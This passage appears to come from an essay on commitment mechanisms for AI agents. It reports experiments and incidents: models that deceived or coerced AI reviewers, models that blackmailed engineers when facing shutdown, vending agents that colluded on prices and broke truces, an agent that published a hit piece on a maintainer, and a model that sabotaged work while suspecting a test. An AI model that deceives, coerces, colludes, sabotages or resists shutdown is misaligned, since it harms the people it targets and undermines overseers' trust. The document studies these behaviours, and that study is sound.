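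Both sides have reasons to misreport baselines. Alice could claim that she would have attacked Bob anyway, which lowers his response baseline. Bob could claim that he would have been rich without Alice, which would let him block almost anything she proposed. Sun and colleagues note that a device can carry out a commitment perfectly and still produce a bad result if someone gives it false information. Records from before the dispute are the best protection, but someone will have to judge the claims that the records don't settle.

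### Can an AI reviewer resist pressure and lies?

An AI model would probably do much of this judging, because agents could submit commitments far faster than people could read them. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of models in a similar job. One agent asked for approval of a data-handling proposal, a piece of code or a research report, and another checked the request against a written policy. All the requests had flaws that justified rejection.

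The experimenters told the first agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the reviewer. For coercion, they gave it tools that could impose costs on the reviewer or put a named person at greater risk of harm, and the reviewer saw alerts when the agent used them. Six models played the attacker and three the reviewer, with 100 runs for each pair, scenario and method. These are the average increases in approval, in percentage points:

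| Instruction to the attacker | All runs | Runs where the attacker followed the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive | 31 | 36 |
| Persuade | 19 | 18 |
| Coerce | 6 | 15 |

Attackers could keep trying after a rejection, while the comparison runs ended at the first decision, so some of each increase may come from the extra attempts. The figure of 15 for coercion is probably too high, because a method that adjusts for which attackers tried to coerce gives a smaller effect.

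Threats alone seem to have had little effect. When reviewers rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion in 80% of cases and said it had no bearing on their decision in 77%. No reviewer gave a threat as its reason for approving a request. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's arguments may have given some reviewers a face-saving excuse to yield, but attackers that threatened constantly did no better than one that almost never made threats.

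Lies and claims that the reviewer couldn't check were much more effective. In the code reviews, attackers often made statements they had no way of knowing were true about how a company would use the software, and reviewers repeated them as fact. A claim about what Alice would have done without a commitment is equally hard to check. A reviewer should therefore get its facts from records and treat the truth of the submitter's unsupported claims as unknown. Limiting the number of appeals would also stop submitters from trying one story after another.

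### Who joins, and who runs it

A strong agent may decline to join, as Alice would if she were confident enough that she would be the one making threats. It could also start a rival mechanism without the rule. A large company might attract enough users to make its own mechanism the standard, since agents want to use the same mechanism as their trading partners. Chan and colleagues warn that dominant companies can profit from making their systems incompatible with others.

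A bad standard can last a long time. Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other how to route internet traffic. Any network can claim to have a route to any other, and nobody verifies the claim. In 2008 an internet provider trying to block YouTube in Pakistan accidentally took it down worldwide. A verifiable version of the protocol exists, but networks have been slow to adopt it because each gains little until many others switch. Including a non-aggression rule from the start would be easier than adding one after agents had built their business around a mechanism without it.

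The rule should also protect those who never join the mechanism. Better cooperation among agents can come at the expense of outsiders, including people who are less able to use the technology. If the mechanism estimated harm only to its members, the members could use it to commit to acting together against everyone else.

The operator may be the most dangerous party, because every member depends on it. It could demand a fee for approving Bob's defensive commitment, or threaten to reveal the identities it holds. Sun and colleagues describe a similar abuse in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid. A dishonest auctioneer reads the bids and inserts a fake one just below the highest, so the winner pays more. Cryptographic seals can prevent this by fixing all the bids before anyone reads them, and a mechanism could seal commitments the same way until their order is settled.

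Seals don't stop an operator from selling approvals. Kohlberg and Neyman's estimates of bribery suggest using several operators, any of whom can approve a commitment, so that they undercut one another. But an extorter would then need to find only one careless or corrupt operator. Requiring every operator's approval makes the rule harder to evade, but it also makes it easier for operators to extort. Publishing the check as code that anybody can run, and letting members challenge a result that doesn't match the code's output, could ease this conflict by giving operators less discretion.

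### Threats that AI agents have made

The best-known tests of coercion by AI models had human targets. In 2025, Anthropic placed models from many developers in fictional situations where they faced being shut down, and some blackmailed the engineers responsible. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, gives blackmail rates of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4, but every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero.

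Anthropic concluded that its safety training had consisted mostly of conversations and hadn't prepared the models to act as agents. Training a model on examples where it passed up chances to misbehave reduced its average rate of misconduct on blackmail and two other tests only from 22% to 15%. Adding the model's ethical reasoning to the examples reduced the rate to 3%. A low score on the blackmail test doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike those in its training. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits can't yet rule out catastrophic actions by its models.

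#### Agents against agents

Smith and colleagues also had agents negotiate a meeting time for their users. An attacker instructed to coerce got its preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when it negotiated fairly. But 44.7% of the coercive negotiations ended with no meeting, which was bad for both users. In most of these failures, the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6. It tended to offer a compromise, and the attacker tended to hold out for more. The experimenters gave these negotiations fewer turns than the others, so the failure rate may be somewhat too high.

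Models differed greatly in how often they made threats. In the review tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run when told to coerce. Across all the settings, Claude Opus 4.6 made threats in 17 of 2,221 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 2,240. The experiment measured what models do when told to coerce, so it doesn't show how often they would make threats on their own initiative.

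The vending simulations come closer to that question because nobody tells the models to coerce or collude. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed for a simulated year and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. In other business simulations, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

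These agents could not make their deals binding. A commitment mechanism would have let them do so, which would have made their cartels more stable. The combined rule would probably not help the customers, because a seller who refuses to go below a fixed price leaves customers no worse off than if that seller had nothing to sell. A mechanism for real markets would therefore need a separate rule against price-fixing.

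#### Incidents outside the laboratory

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a widely used graphics library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the agent then researched him and published an article accusing him of protecting his "little fiefdom". The agent later apologized but kept submitting code to other projects.

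In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh, the target, says that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. At the time, nobody could tell who ran the agent or whether a person had ordered the attack. The operator came forward anonymously later that month and, according to The Decoder, claimed not to have commissioned the article or read it before it appeared. Identity binding would have given Shambaugh somebody to hold responsible from the first day.

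Lynch and colleagues describe the article as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision, but a filter for threats could easily have missed it. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models that researchers rewarded for misbehaving, uses an automatic grader that counts a response as blackmail only if the model contacts the person and implies that it will leak information unless they comply. As far as these accounts show, MJ Rathbun published its article without ever making a conditional threat. Like the earlier smear campaign against T, the article could show a target the consequences of refusing without stating a demand.

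A second reported case is much less certain. Inc. Russia, relaying a TechCrunch story, quotes an AI security investor who said a company's agent found compromising emails and threatened to send them to the board after an employee tried to stop it from doing something. The investor's firm has a stake in a company that sells protection against such behaviour, and the report names neither the employer nor the agent.

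#### How far the tests carry over

Lynch and colleagues explain why rates from staged tests are poor forecasts. They adjusted their scenarios until some model failed, so a model with a low rate may not have been tested on a version in which it would fail. Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced that suspicion in 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, but there were too few runs to tell whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

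The larger gap for agents that deal with each other is that none of these tests let an agent make a threat it couldn't take back. The reviewers who dismissed threats were facing agents that could still back down, whereas Bob faces a program that will certainly press the button. Researchers could rerun the scheduling negotiations with no commitment device, with an unrestricted one, and with one that applies the combined rule. Comparing how often agents reach a deal, and on what terms, would show whether the rule prevents extortion and how many honest agreements it blocks.
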